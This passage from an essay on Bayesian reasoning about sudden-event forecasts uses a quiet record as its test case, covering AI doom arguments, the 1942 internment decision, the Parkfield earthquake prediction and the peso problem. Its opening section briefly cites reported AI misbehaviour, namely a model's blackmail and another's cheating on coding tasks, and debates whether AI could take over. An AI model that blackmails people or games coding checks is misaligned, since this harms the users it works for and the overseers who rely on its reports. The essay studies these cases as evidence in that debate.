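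The usual reply is that missing evidence counts against a hypothesis only if the hypothesis predicted that evidence. S.K., who answered the essay line by line online, points out that no known model could survive on its own or take over, so a model that destroyed humanity now would gain nothing. On that view, the forecast never predicted that today's systems would plot openly.

Bayes' rule supports the principle but does not settle the case. Suppose there was a 1% chance that people would have caught a system plotting by now if advanced AI is harmless. If the chance was only 5% under the forecast of catastrophe, as S.K.'s reply suggests, then catching no such system lowers the forecast's probability from 50% to 49%. If the chance was 60%, which is closer to Barnett and colleagues' reading, the forecast's probability falls to 29%. Much of the disagreement is therefore about how likely such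 a discovery was under the forecast. If Yudkowsky and Soares choose that number only after seeing the record, they have the same problem as the engineer who never gave a probability for her first ten years.

Barnett and colleagues suspect that something like this has happened. They say the two writers foresaw neither language models nor how easy it would be to make such capable systems friendly, yet have consistently claimed that their theories were compatible with the new evidence. If the earlier theory implied that such systems would be hard to control, their good behaviour should have weakened support for it. But Barnett and colleagues don't quote the earlier forecasts, and they leave open whether the old claims were specific and later reinterpreted, or just vague.

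The book would be wrong if someone built a superintelligence with present methods and people survived, so "unfalsifiable" is too strong a word for the forecast itself. But nobody can safely run this test.

Yudkowsky and Soares also claim some support from present systems. In an online appendix they list six kinds of bad behaviour, including blackmail by Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 and cheating on coding tasks by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. They write that their theory predicts just this behaviour, in contrast with the theory that AI is easy to make nice. By Yudkowsky's own rule of conserved evidence, the absence of such behaviour would then have counted against their theory. If the behaviour had a 90% chance of appearing by now under their theory and a 60% chance under its rival, the list multiplies their theory's odds by 1.5, whereas a record free of such behaviour would have divided them by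 four.

So if they count the bad behaviour of present systems as evidence, they must count the good behaviour too. They can consistently give the good behaviour much less weight, because companies train for it and a chatbot would sound friendly under either theory. Barnett and colleagues reject the list anyway because they consider blackmail, cheating and antisemitism human vices, not signs of alien motives. S.K. replies that some of the behaviour is alien enough, such as GPT-4o's obsession with spirals.

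### How much the argument is worth

Barnett and colleagues compare the book's reasoning to suspicion of a coworker who brings homemade cookies to the office. The cookies could be a kindness or part of a plot to poison everyone, and a clever poisoner would look just as friendly. The cookies are therefore weak evidence of goodwill, but people eat them because they know that coworkers very seldom poison each other. Discounting the friendly gesture doesn't make a plot any more likely than this low base rate.

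Nobody has a comparable base rate for superintelligent AI, so each side has to defend its starting probability in another way. Yudkowsky and Soares argue from evolution, which shaped people to reproduce but left them with a taste for ice cream that nobody would have predicted. Barnett and colleagues answer that evolution can select only genes, while training a neural network adjusts every parameter directly. They think this is closer to how a brain learns, and that children raised where everyone condemns lending at interest will reliably come to condemn it too. S.K. objects that people brought up to condemn extramarital sex still have it. None of these arguments depends on how well AI systems have behaved so far.

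If the behaviour of weak systems is poor evidence about strong ones, it is inconsistent to dismiss only the reassuring results. A weak model's blackmail is also poorer evidence than it looks, and so are failures in a traffic simulation with a few dozen units.

The dam example shows how far the argument can move an estimate. Suppose a resident began with a 20% chance that the engineer's forecast was right and an 80% chance that the dam would never fail. He assumed that if she was right, the dam had a 40% chance of failing during the ten quiet years, so when it survived he lowered his estimate to 13%. She then proves that those years were dry and that the chance of failure was only 5%. He should raise his estimate to 19%. If the dam had no chance of failing in those years, he should return to 20%, but no fact about the dry weather would justify a higher figure. For that he would need evidence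 of the flaw itself, such as a cracked sample from inside the wall.

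## The view that silence is itself a warning

The dry weather could not raise the resident's estimate above his starting figure. But in early 1942, officials on the American West Coast argued that the absence of sabotage showed that sabotage was coming.

After Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, on 7 December 1941, many people expected the next attack to have help from a fifth column, or secret supporters of the enemy inside the country. They suspected the roughly 112,000 people of Japanese descent on the West Coast, about two-thirds of whom were American citizens. Ten weeks into the war, nobody had found any sabotage by this group.

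On 14 February 1942, Lieutenant General John DeWitt, who commanded the army on the West Coast, recommended that the Secretary of War remove everyone of Japanese ancestry from the coast. DeWitt wrote that there were "indications" that they were organized and ready to act together at a good moment, but he did not describe those indications. He added that the absence of sabotage so far was "a disturbing and confirming indication that such action will be taken". The full text is in Western Defense Command's *Japanese Evacuation from the West Coast* (1943).

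Earl Warren, then California's attorney general, made the same argument to a congressional hearing a week later. In the extract *California Attorney General Earl Warren* (1942), he says the silence convinced him "more than perhaps any other factor" that the enemy had timed its sabotage as it had timed Pearl Harbor. He thought California had not had a disaster only because the enemy had chosen a later date.

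Warren also had other evidence. His written statement, *Testimony of Hon. Earl Warren, Attorney General of the State of California* (1942), describes maps of Japanese-held land near airfields, railways, power lines and oil fields. It says that in Santa Barbara County, Japanese farmers worked land around the oil fields of the Santa Maria Valley but none in the Santa Ynez Valley, which had equally good soil but nothing worth sabotaging. But the maps showed only Japanese-held land, so they could not show whether other farmers lived further from the power lines. Warren accepted that many of the Japanese landholders were there by coincidence. At most, the maps showed that the landholders could have carried out sabotage if they had wanted to. Western Defense Command later repeated the Santa Barbara passage almost word for word, so its report is not an independent source for the claim.

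### What followed, and what the inquiry found

On 19 February, two days before Warren testified, President Franklin Roosevelt signed Executive Order 9066, which let the army exclude anyone from areas it chose. In October, DeWitt (1942) reported in *Separation of Kibei from Nisei* that his command would have handed over about 108,000 people to the agency running the inland camps by the start of November. According to the encyclopedia article *Internment of Japanese Americans*, the government imprisoned about 120,000 people in all, 62% of them American citizens.

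Forty years later, a federal commission examined the decision. The National Park Service's *Executive Order 9066*, a chapter of the commission's report, states that the government had conceded at every point that it had no evidence of sabotage, espionage or fifth-column activity by people of Japanese descent on the coast in February 1942.

The intelligence services had looked for a threat and found only a small one. K. D. Ringle, a naval intelligence officer who had helped break a Japanese spy ring, estimated that about 3% of the ethnic Japanese in the country might act as saboteurs or spies, and that the authorities could identify them individually. J. Edgar Hoover, the FBI director, thought the demand for mass removal came from political pressure. None of Roosevelt's intelligence sources recommended mass removal.

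DeWitt also believed that spies on shore were sending radio messages to Japanese submarines. The Federal Communications Commission, which monitored broadcasts, had no active case of an enemy alien with a transmitter. Its staff found that the army and navy were reporting each other's broadcasts as Japanese. DeWitt's final report repeated the claim anyway. In *Office Memorandum*, Ennis listed it among "numerous false statements" and advised his colleagues at the Justice Department not to cite the report as a justification.

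The federal commission observed that DeWitt's strongest argument that an attack was planned was the absence of any attack so far. It condemned this argument as "vicious" and about as unprofessional as military reasoning could be.

### Why a disciplined enemy would wait

The commission's verdict is fair, but the idea behind DeWitt's sentence has some logic. Saboteurs who burned down a warehouse in January would alert guards along the coast and might be arrested before they could help an invasion, so a disciplined organization would tell its members to wait.

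Karl Bendetsen, an army officer who later became DeWitt's chief aide, made this case on 4 February. He wrote that most experts considered a majority of American-born Japanese to be "well controlled and disciplined by the enemy", and expected them to begin organized sabotage at the proper time, particularly during a Japanese raid. (The commission could not find out who these experts were.)

If a disciplined conspiracy existed, people should have expected ten quiet weeks. Hostile individuals acting alone would have had no reason to wait for each other, and some of them would probably have acted already. Silence is therefore more probable if there is a conspiracy than if there is scattered hostility.

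Some people did expect scattered sabotage. Before Pearl Harbor, Curtis Munson, a businessman who gathered intelligence for Roosevelt, reported that there was no Japanese "problem" on the coast and that there would be no armed uprising. But he also expected "undoubtedly some sabotage" financed by Japan, according to Carter's (1941) summary, *Memorandum on C.B. Munson's Report 'Japanese on the West Coast'*. The weeks without sabotage counted against that part of his forecast.

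Yudkowsky replies in *Absence of Evidence Is Evidence of Absence* that silence is even more probable if there is no fifth column. Saboteurs who mean to wait may lose patience or make a mistake, which can't happen if no one is planning sabotage. The silence should therefore have made everyone more confident that no fifth column existed.

Bendetsen's premise and Yudkowsky's reply can both be true, because they compare the conspiracy with different alternatives. A reader of Yudkowsky's essay pointed out that people in 1942 were considering at least three hypotheses: no sabotage, sabotage without coordination, and a disciplined secret organization.

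### The three hypotheses together

A made-up example shows how both comparisons can be correct. Suppose an official assigns a probability of 20% to a coordinated attack, 50% to scattered sabotage and 30% to no threat. He thinks the chance of ten weeks of silence is 95% if an organization is waiting to attack, 10% if there are scattered saboteurs, and 100% if there is no threat.

| Hypothesis | Probability before | Chance of silence | After silence | After early scattered sabotage |
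|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated attack | 20% | 95% | 35% | 2% |
| Scattered sabotage | 50% | 10% | 9% | 98% |
| No threat | 30% | 100% | 56% | 0% |

The average chance of silence is 19% + 5% + 30% = 54%. Silence is more likely than that if a coordinated attack is coming, so the probability of a coordinated attack rises from 20% to 35%. The probability of no threat rises even more, from 30% to 56%, so the total probability of any threat falls from 70% to 44%. The official should therefore worry more about a coordinated attack than he did before, even though he should also be more confident that there is no threat.

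The last column shows the probabilities if small acts of sabotage do occur in the first ten weeks. If a coordinated attack were being planned, there was only a 5% chance that members would break discipline and commit such acts, so the probability of a coordinated attack falls to about 2%. The sabotage also rules out "no threat", which raises the total probability of danger to 100%. Since silence makes a coordinated attack more probable, conservation of expected evidence requires that sabotage make it less probable.

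### Support by eliminating rivals

As with the dam that showed no leaks, silence can raise the probability of a sudden-event forecast by eliminating rival forecasts of earlier trouble. It cannot raise the forecast's odds relative to "never". In the example, silence multiplies the odds of a coordinated attack relative to scattered sabotage by 9.5 (3.2 bits in favour of the attack), but multiplies its odds relative to "no threat" by 0.95 (0.07 bits against it).

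The size of the gain depends on how probable the eliminated rival was beforehand. If the official had given scattered sabotage only 5% and "no threat" 75%, the same silence would have raised the probability of a coordinated attack from 20% to just 20.1%. Silence therefore supports the forecast most for people who already expected another kind of trouble, and gives those who expected no trouble almost no reason to change their minds.

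Silence also cannot raise the probability of a coordinated attack above 40%, even if it rules out scattered sabotage completely. The official's starting odds of a coordinated attack against "no threat" were 2:3, and silence can only lower them.

If the silence continues, the gain eventually turns into a loss. The next table assumes that each further ten-week period has the same chances of being quiet as the first.

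| Quiet ten-week periods | Coordinated attack | Scattered sabotage | No threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 50% | 30% |
| 1 | 35% | 9% | 56% |
| 2 | 37% | 1% | 62% |
| 3 | 36% | 0.1% | 64% |
| 10 | 29% | almost 0% | 71% |
| 20 | 19% | almost 0% | 81% |

By the third period, scattered sabotage has almost no probability left to lose, so each further quiet period mainly shifts a little probability from a coordinated attack to "no threat". After twenty periods, a coordinated attack is less probable than it was at the start. An official who finds the silence more ominous each month is repeatedly counting the elimination of scattered sabotage as new evidence.

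### The possibility that Warren and DeWitt left out

Warren and DeWitt compared two threats and gave no weight to the possibility that there was none. DeWitt didn't mention it when he interpreted the silence. Warren mentioned people who thought nobody had planned sabotage, but only to call their opinion unfortunate. He also called delay "the only reason" there had been no disaster, which rules out the absence of a plot as an explanation.

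If the official leaves out "no threat" and divides all his probability between the two threats in the same proportion as before, a coordinated attack starts at 29% and scattered sabotage at 71%. After silence, the coordinated attack rises to 79%, compared with 35% when "no threat" is included. The total probability of a threat stays at 100% whatever happens, because he assumed a threat from the beginning.

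DeWitt's recommendation shows that this assumption came from his views about race. He called the Japanese "an enemy race" and wrote that birth and citizenship in the United States left their "racial strains" undiluted, so he counted all 112,000 people as potential enemies. Someone who believes this will see any quiet period as a delay. Ten weeks without sabotage could not justify the racial views behind his confidence that an attack was coming.

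A more careful official could have defended the alarm by pointing to the size of the possible damage. Suppose scattered sabotage would do one unit of harm and a coordinated attack would do ten. The expected harm would then rise from 2.5 units before the silence (0.2 × 10 + 0.5 × 1) to 3.6 units after it. He would be right to worry more, even though the total probability of a threat had fallen.

But by the same reasoning, he should worry less if he finds a burnt warehouse, because early sabotage would suggest that the saboteurs were undisciplined and so reduce the expected harm to 1.2 units. One reader of Yudkowsky's essay was sure that the authorities would have used any real sabotage as a further reason to lock people up. The army's record gives some support to this suspicion. Hoover mocked the army for "losing their heads" over damaged power lines in what he called the Booneville Dam affair.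 Cattle had caused the damage by scratching their backs on the wires.

### Evidence that could have separated a plot from no plot

Since silence could not favour a waiting fifth column over no fifth column, the case for one had to rest on other evidence. Some of Yudkowsky's readers defend Warren by suggesting that he may have relied on secret information, such as decoded Japanese messages about a spy network. If so, the messages were the evidence, and officials should have judged the threat by their contents. Spies are also poor evidence of saboteurs. Ringle and Hoover both knew that Japan had used white agents for espionage, and most of the few people whom mainland courts convicted of being illegal Japanese agents were not ethnic Japanese.

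Pearl Harbor was a much better test. Bendetsen said the fifth column was waiting for a Japanese attack, and Hawaii had both an attack and a large population of Japanese descent. According to another National Park Service chapter, Naval Intelligence, the FBI and Military Intelligence all concluded that there had been no sabotage there. Munson saw the importance of this at once, writing that "an attack is the proof of the pudding."

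If a coordinated fifth column would have had an 80% chance of showing itself during the attack on Pearl Harbor, then the fact that none did divides the odds of a coordinated plot versus no threat by five, from 19:30 after the quiet weeks to about 1:8. The 80% may be too high, because Japan might have kept its plans from its supporters in Hawaii to protect the surprise. But Warren expected sabotage to be timed as the Pearl Harbor attack was, so he could hardly have called the lack of fifth-column activity during that attack irrelevant.

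Most people on the West Coast had wrongly heard that a fifth column had been at work in Hawaii. Frank Knox, the Secretary of the Navy, told reporters on 15 December that fifth-column work there had been the most effective of the war, with the possible exception of Norway. His official report, published the next day, did not mention any, but West Coast newspapers ran headlines such as "Fifth Column Treachery Told". No senior official promptly corrected him. To readers who believed it, the story seemed strong evidence that a fifth column would wait for an attack and then strike, which made it easier to mistake the quiet weeks that followed for preparation.

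## Does the danger grow while one waits? Evidence from earthquakes

The officials who saw the quiet weeks of early 1942 as a sign of preparation assumed that the danger was growing while they waited, whereas people who cite a long safe record usually assume that it is shrinking. Either assumption can be right, because how a quiet year affects the next year's danger depends on how the hazard behaves and how well people understand it.

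If people know the size of a hazard and know that it is the same every year, they learn nothing by waiting. A radioactive atom with a known decay rate has the same chance of decaying tomorrow whether it has already lasted a day or a century.

If the hazard is constant but people are unsure of its size, each quiet year lowers their estimate. Suppose a dam's yearly chance of failing is equally likely to be 10% or 1%, giving an expected hazard of 5.5%. Thirty quiet years have a probability of 0.9³⁰, or 4.2%, at the higher rate and 0.99³⁰, or 74%, at the lower one. After those years, the higher rate is only 5.4% likely, and the expected hazard is 0.054 × 10% + 0.946 × 1%, or about 1.5%. The dam has not changed, but people have learned that it was probably the safer kind all along. Their estimate can never fall below 1%, however long they wait. Laplace's rule applies the same reasoning to every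 possible rate instead of two.

A hazard can also grow over time. Suppose a flaw is certain to bring the dam down within forty years, with every year equally likely. The chance of failure in the first year is 1/40. If the dam survives thirty years, only ten remain, so the chance that it fails in the next year is 1/10.

| Quiet years so far | Known constant hazard | Constant hazard of either 10% or 1% | Failure certain within 40 years |
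|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5% | 5.5% | 2.5% |
| 10 | 5.5% | 3.5% | 3.3% |
| 20 | 5.5% | 2.2% | 5% |
| 30 | 5.5% | 1.5% | 10% |

The town can't tell which column it is in from the thirty years alone; it also needs to know something about how dams fail. Seismologists are better placed than most forecasters here, because they know that strain accumulates along faults and can measure it.

### The forecast at Parkfield

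Two plates of the Earth's crust slide past each other along California's San Andreas fault at about 3.5 cm a year. Where the fault is stuck, the rock on either side bends until the fault suddenly slips. A stuck patch about 25 km long lies near the village of Parkfield, between a stretch that creeps steadily and one that moves only in great earthquakes. Earthquakes of about magnitude 6 struck there in 1857, 1881, 1901, 1922, 1934 and 1966, on average 22 years apart.

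Bakun and Lindh (1985) turned this series into a forecast in *The Parkfield, California, Earthquake Prediction Experiment*. They assumed that strain built up at 2.8 cm a year and that each earthquake released 60 cm of it, which takes about 21 years to replace. In their model, the patch always failed by the time the stress reached a fixed threshold, so an earthquake could not come late, though a smaller shock nearby might occasionally set it off early.

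The 1934 earthquake had come about ten years too soon, so Bakun and Lindh treated it as one of these early failures and left it out. The 44 years from 1922 to 1966 then counted as two regular intervals. A straight line through the five remaining dates gave January 1988 for the next earthquake, with a 95% confidence interval of plus or minus 5.2 years. They concluded that it should happen before 1993.

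They were much less confident in an endnote, where they warned that the interval meant very little because it was based on so few earthquakes. They also reported another analysis, which gave a 67% chance of an earthquake by spring 1993. For comparison, they calculated that a constant hazard of one earthquake every 21.9 years would give 31%.

Officials used the 95% figure. According to *Earthquake prediction lessons from Parkfield Experiment* (1993), this was the first earthquake prediction that the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council (NEPEC), a federal panel, ever approved. The US Geological Survey and the state of California each contributed a million dollars to start filling the area with instruments. In October 1992 a small earthquake there triggered the highest level of alert, which meant a 37% chance of the expected earthquake within three days. The expected earthquake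 didn't come, as should happen after nearly two in three such alerts.

The deadline passed without the earthquake. The probability of eight quiet years was 5% under Bakun and Lindh's published forecast, 33% under the analysis in their endnote and 69% under a constant hazard. Those years therefore cut the odds of the published forecast against a constant hazard by a factor of about 14 (3.8 bits), but only halved the odds of the endnote version.

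James Savage, a geophysicist at the Geological Survey, had objected before the deadline. In *Criticism of some forecasts of the National Earthquake Prediction Evaluation Council*, Savage (1991) called the explanation of the 1934 earthquake ad hoc and put the chance of an earthquake between 1985 and 1993 at about 60%, give or take 20 points. In *The Parkfield prediction fallacy*, Savage (1993) pointed out that the 95% interval ran in both directions from 1988, so it included dates that by 1985 had already passed without the earthquake. An interval covering only the remaining dates would have ended in October 1991, so the forecast had failed more than a year earlier than people thought.

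*Earthquake Research at Parkfield, California, for 1993 and Beyond*, by the NEPEC Working Group, a review panel, reached a similar verdict. Surveying data now showed that the 1934 and 1966 earthquakes had moved the ground by different amounts, so the assumption of identical earthquakes was wrong. The panel thought that Bakun and Lindh should have included the chance that their model was mistaken. If they had given even odds to the model and to a constant hazard, their forecast would have been 63% instead of 95%, and after eight years without the earthquake they would have put the chance that the model was right at only 7%.

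But the panel still considered Parkfield the most likely place in the country to observe a moderate earthquake. Recent estimates clustered around a 10% chance of an earthquake each year, about twice the long-run average of 4.6%. Trust in the specific forecast had collapsed, but the estimated danger for the coming year was high, as it was for Castro after the pundit had been wrong about him.

### What the instruments recorded

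The earthquake came on 28 September 2004, more than eleven years after the deadline. At the panel's estimate of 10% a year, a wait at least that long had a probability of about 29%, so the delay was only weak evidence against the estimate.

In CISN's *Comparison with the forecast*, California's monitoring agencies found that the earthquake matched the forecast in size, at magnitude 6.0, and in the section of fault that broke, but that the timing had "clearly failed". The break also ran from southeast to northwest, the opposite direction to the previous three, and there was no magnitude 5 foreshock like those that came 17 minutes before the main shocks of 1934 and 1966.

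The 2004 Parkfield earthquake offered one of the best chances to see a warning, because researchers already had water wells, strain meters, seismometers and electric and magnetic sensors in place around the fault. They recorded nothing statistically significant before the earthquake, according to Harris and Arrowsmith (2006) in *Introduction to the Special Issue on the 2004 Parkfield Earthquake*.

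Johnston, Borcherdt and colleagues (2006), in *Continuous borehole strain and pore pressure in the near field*, looked for accelerating strain in the weeks, hours and seconds before the earthquake and found none. In the final seconds the strain was steady to about one part in a hundred billion, or a ten-thousandth of a millimetre over ten kilometres. They calculated that the slip that started the earthquake covered a patch less than 30 metres across. They argue that useful short-term prediction is impossible if damaging earthquakes grow from patches that small.

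The lack of unusual instrument readings was therefore no reason to feel safe on the morning of the earthquake. It would have been reassuring only if an approaching earthquake was likely to affect the readings. In 1985 people had some reason to hope that it was, because an irrigation pipe across the fault had broken about nine hours before the 1966 earthquake, but one broken pipe was weak evidence.

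Strain built up on the fault just as Bakun and Lindh had assumed, but it was a poor guide to the date of the next earthquake. Harris and Arrowsmith report that, long before 2004, the fault had regained all the strain it lost in 1966. A 1983 earthquake at Coalinga, 40 km away, may have relieved some of the stress, but calculations suggest that this would have delayed the next earthquake on the fault by a few years at most. Another simple model predicts that a longer wait leads to a bigger earthquake, but that did not happen either.

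### Testing the idea on many faults

Testing whether long-quiet faults are more dangerous in general requires evidence from more than one fault. According to the seismic-gap hypothesis, the chance of a large earthquake grows with the time since the last one, so large earthquakes are more likely in "gaps" where none has happened recently. In 1979 William McCann and colleagues used this hypothesis to rank zones around the Pacific as having high, medium or low potential for large earthquakes.

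Kagan and Jackson (1991), in *Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, checked the ranking against the more than forty earthquakes of magnitude 7 or above that struck in the next ten years. They rejected the claim that a long quiet period raises the danger.

Nishenko and Sykes (1993), who had helped make the 1979 map, responded in *Comment on "Seismic gap hypothesis"*. By then Nishenko had also produced a more exact forecast. He gave each of about a hundred zones a typical earthquake size and an average interval between such earthquakes, and stated the probability of one within 5, 10 and 20 years of the start of 1989. This made the hypothesis much easier to test, because critics no longer had to decide what "high potential" meant. Kagan and Jackson (1995), in *New Seismic Gap Hypothesis*, tested the five-year probabilities and rejected this version too.

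The result could still depend on which earthquakes count as "filling" a gap, so Rong, Jackson and Kagan tried more than one definition in a later test, *Seismic Gaps and Earthquakes*. When they counted only earthquakes at least as large as Nishenko had specified, the number of filled zones did not match his forecast. When they also counted earthquakes up to half a magnitude smaller, the number matched, but the forecast still did worse than one that assumed a constant hazard in each zone. On the 1979 map, the danger seemed lower in the gaps than elsewhere.

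Strain accumulates on every stuck fault, yet long-quiet zones are no more dangerous than others. One reason is that a zone that has stayed quiet for a long time is more likely to be one with a low hazard. If half of all zones had the 10% hazard of the earlier example and half had 1%, about 95% of the zones still quiet after thirty years would be 1% zones. A forecaster who took longer quiet to mean greater danger would then rank the safest zones as the most dangerous. Earthquakes also tend to cluster, so a recent one may be a sign of more to come. Neither effect stops the hazard from rising on a single fault, but Kagan and Jackson's tests count against using elapsed time to pick out the dangerous zones, as planners would want to do.

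Long-term forecasters accept that large earthquakes are not strictly periodic, and the dispute is over how irregular they are. A common measure is aperiodicity, the standard deviation of the intervals between earthquakes divided by their mean. It is 0 for a perfectly regular series and 1 for a constant hazard. CISN gives a typical range of 0.3 to 0.7 and, using the methods of an official Californian forecast of the time, puts Parkfield at 0.44. The standard deviation is then about 11 years, so by this measure the 38-year wait before the 2004 earthquake was not unusually long, even though the average interval is under 25 years.

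The official calculations of that period also allowed for uncertain parameters and for faults that affect one another. Jackson and Kagan (2006) complain in *The 2004 Parkfield Earthquake, the 1985 Prediction, and Characteristic Earthquakes* that these changes make the models harder to refute. They are right, but the review panel had asked for this wider allowance for uncertainty. The 95% forecast was easy to refute mainly because it was overconfident.

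Earthquake forecasters still use elapsed time. Northwestern University's *Forecasting earthquakes that get off schedule* (2023) describes a new model that uses the order and timing of all known earthquakes on a fault. Existing models used only the average interval between earthquakes and the time since the last one. The new model's designers hope it will capture the clusters that a simple average hides.

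### When the average interval is uncertain

Forecasters usually know the average interval between earthquakes on a fault only roughly, because they have records of few past earthquakes. In *The longer it has been since the last earthquake*, Davis, Jackson and Kagan (1989) examined how this uncertainty affects the expected wait. Previous methods had estimated the average from completed intervals and applied it to the current one. Davis and colleagues argued that the time since the last earthquake, which they called the "seismic drought", is also a partial measurement. If a fault has been quiet for forty years, at least one of its intervals exceeds forty years, which is a reason to raise the estimated average. They therefore included the drought in their estimates, and averaged over all plausible values of the mean and variance instead of picking one of each. This changed the results most for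 long droughts on faults with few recorded earthquakes, and a longer wait so far could mean a longer expected wait still to come.

A hypothetical fault shows how this can happen even though strain is building up. Suppose the fault is equally likely, at the start, to be fast or slow. If it is fast, the next earthquake is equally likely at any time in the 40 years after the last one, and if it is slow, at any time in the 200 years after.

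| Quiet years so far | Chance that the fault is fast | Chance of an earthquake in the next year | Expected remaining wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.5% | 60 years |
| 20 | 36% | 2.1% | 61 years |
| 30 | 23% | 2.7% | 67 years |
| 39 | 3% | 3.6% | 78 years |
| 40 | 0% | 0.6% | 80 years |

Whether the fault is fast or slow, each quiet year shortens the remaining wait. But each quiet year also makes it more probable that the fault is slow, so the expected wait, averaged over both possibilities, gets longer. Meanwhile, the chance of an earthquake in the next year more than doubles before the fast fault is ruled out, then drops to a sixth of what it was.

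California as a whole has had such a drought. Mary Caperton Morton, a science journalist, reports that in 2018 the state reached a hundred years without a major earthquake on any of its three most notorious faults, a lull unprecedented in the past thousand years. David Jackson had suggested in 2014 that the lull might be quite normal, because geologists who date old earthquakes from layers of soil may have counted too many. If so, the lull was evidence against the estimated rate of earthquakes, though many people would take it to mean that one is overdue.

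### Gott's argument from age

The physicist J. Richard Gott applied the idea that a long past suggests a long future to almost everything, including the Berlin Wall, Stonehenge and the human race. If nothing is special about the moment at which someone observes a thing, the fraction r of its total life that has already passed is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 1. Its remaining life is more than k times its present age exactly when r is less than 1/(1 + k), so:

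P(future > k × past) = 1/(1 + k)

A thing has an even chance of lasting at least as long again as it already has, and a 95% chance of lasting between 1/39 and 39 times that long further. Sevilla and Erdil's rule for quiet records uses the same formula, where k is the number of further quiet years divided by the number so far.

Monton and Kierland, in *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age*, defend the core of this argument with a story about a park of geysers on an unfamiliar planet. One has been shooting for ten minutes and another for many years. A visitor who knows nothing else about geysers would be amazed if the second stopped just as she arrived, but not if the first did.

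They also show that the argument follows from Bayes' rule. Gott starts by giving each total lifetime T a probability proportional to 1/T. Given T, every present age up to T is equally likely, which contributes another factor of 1/T. The result is proportional to 1/T² for every T longer than the present age, and adding up those values gives the formula above. The physicist E. T. Jaynes had shown that 1/T is the only starting probability that gives the same results whether the visitor measures time in minutes or years.

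Carlton Caves and Ken Olum, also physicists, objected that people are more likely to come across things that last longer. Correcting for this multiplies the probabilities by T, which cancels one of the two factors. The visitor then learns from a thing's age only that it lasts at least that long. Monton and Kierland reply that the visitor's starting beliefs can be about geysers that exist now, in which case they already include the correction. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion depend heavily on her starting beliefs.

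They accept that dependence. When the decay rate is known, age does not affect the expected remaining lifetime. Older adults can expect fewer remaining years than younger ones. Gott's rule is for cases where people have no information about how long such things last, and he agrees that data should override it.

In 1985 the fault at Parkfield had been quiet for 19 years, so Gott's formula gives a 19/27, or 70%, chance of another eight quiet years. That is close to the constant-hazard estimate and much better than the official 5%. But the formula also gives a 9% chance of another 190 quiet years, which is absurdly high for a fault that had produced six earthquakes in 109 years.

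### Dangers that may never come

There will be another earthquake at Parkfield because the plates keep moving. When the 1993 deadline passed without an earthquake, the probability that Bakun and Lindh had assigned to the period before it could only shift to later dates. If a forecast period for nuclear war or an AI catastrophe passes without the event, some of the probability can shift to the event never happening.

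This greatly reduces the effect of a growing hazard. In the dam example, the flaw is certain to bring the dam down within forty years. If there is only a 50% chance that the flaw exists, then after n years without a failure, the chance of failure in the next year is 1/(80 − n).

| Quiet years so far | Next-year danger if the flaw is certain | Next-year danger if the flaw is 50% likely |
|---|---|---|
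| 0 | 2.5% | 1.3% |
| 30 | 10% | 2% |
| 39 | 100% | 2.4% |

The danger still grows, as it did for the guests with the crackers, but it less than doubles in 39 years instead of rising fortyfold. Davis and colleagues could calculate the expected remaining wait for an earthquake on a fault, but the expected wait for the dam to fail is infinite because it may stand forever.

So a forecaster who shows that something is accumulating, whether strain, warheads or computing power, also has to give reasons to think that it will end in the disaster and not harmlessly. Strain is released harmlessly on the creeping stretch of the San Andreas fault just northwest of Parkfield, where the same plates move past each other but the fault slips a little at a time. Nobody knows of an earthquake of magnitude 6 or more on that stretch.

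## Does the forecast predict anything else first? Currency markets and AI

Many forecasts of sudden events rest on a mechanism, such as strain on a fault, that should have other effects before the disaster. Suppose the engineer explains that salt is corroding the steel rods inside the dam. The wall may look sound until the day it fails, but a sample drilled from it should contain rust. If a sample has a 90% chance of containing rust when she is right and a 30% chance when the dam will never fail, finding rust triples the odds of her forecast relative to "never", and finding clean steel divides those odds by seven.

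Rust supports her case only because it is less likely in a sound dam than in an unsound one. Economists needed a similar sign when they tried to interpret the price of the Mexican peso.

### The peso problem

From 1954 the Mexican government held the peso at 8 US cents. In the years before 1976, banks paid more interest on pesos than on dollars, and traders set the forward price, the price agreed today for a later exchange, below 8 cents. Both suggested that people expected the peso to fall, but it stayed at 8 cents until the government gave up the fixed rate at the end of August 1976. The peso soon dropped to about 5 cents.

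Sensible expectations about a rare event can look like a forecasting error if the event is missing from the data. Economists call this the peso problem. Suppose traders see a 10% chance that the peso will fall to 5 cents within a year, and otherwise expect it to stay at 8. The average weighted by probability is 7.7 cents, so that will be the forward price if traders want no extra reward for risk. If American banks pay 6% interest, Mexican banks will have to pay about 10.1% to attract the same savers.

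In every year without a devaluation, the forward price turns out to be 0.3 cents too low. With a 10% risk of devaluation every year, there is a 59% chance of five such years in a row. A statistician who studies those five years will find the same error each time and may conclude that the traders were irrational, even if they judged the risk correctly. When the peso falls, a saver holding pesos loses as much as he earned from nine years of the extra interest.

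The prices before August 1976 therefore fitted at least two readings. Traders may have judged a real danger correctly, or they may have been needlessly afraid. (They may also have wanted a reward for holding a risky currency, which would lower the forward price even if they thought a fall unlikely.)

Other evidence could have helped distinguish the two readings. A central bank defends a fixed rate by selling dollars to anyone selling pesos. If prices rise faster in Mexico than in the United States, Mexican goods become more expensive abroad, more people want dollars, and the bank must run down its reserves or borrow. A well-founded fear of devaluation should therefore grow as reserves shrink and ease as they recover, while groundless fear need not follow reserves. Mexican prices had been rising faster than American prices, and the government's foreign debt had grown quickly.

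Such signs can outweigh a quiet record. In the example, five years without a devaluation multiply the odds of the 10% forecast against a perfectly safe peso by 0.59, or 0.8 bits against the forecast. If shrinking reserves had an 80% chance under the forecast and a 20% chance otherwise, seeing them multiplies the odds by four, or two bits in its favour. Together the two observations raise the odds by a factor of 2.4. So a forecast of a sudden event can gain support against "never" during a quiet period, provided its mechanism makes some other observation more likely than it would be under "never".

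The 1976 devaluation showed that the traders' fear had not been absurd, but not that they had estimated the risk correctly. A sequence of four years without a devaluation and then one in the fifth is only 1.6 times as probable at a 10% yearly risk as at 5%.

### An unseen disaster can fit any price

The same reasoning can justify almost any price. The economists Hui Chen, Winston Dou and Leonid Kogan examine this problem in *Measuring "Dark Matter" in Asset Pricing Models*. Some other economists attribute the high average return on shares to investors' fear of a rare economic disaster. Because the data contain few or no disasters, a modeller can set the disaster's probability and size to whatever values match the prices.

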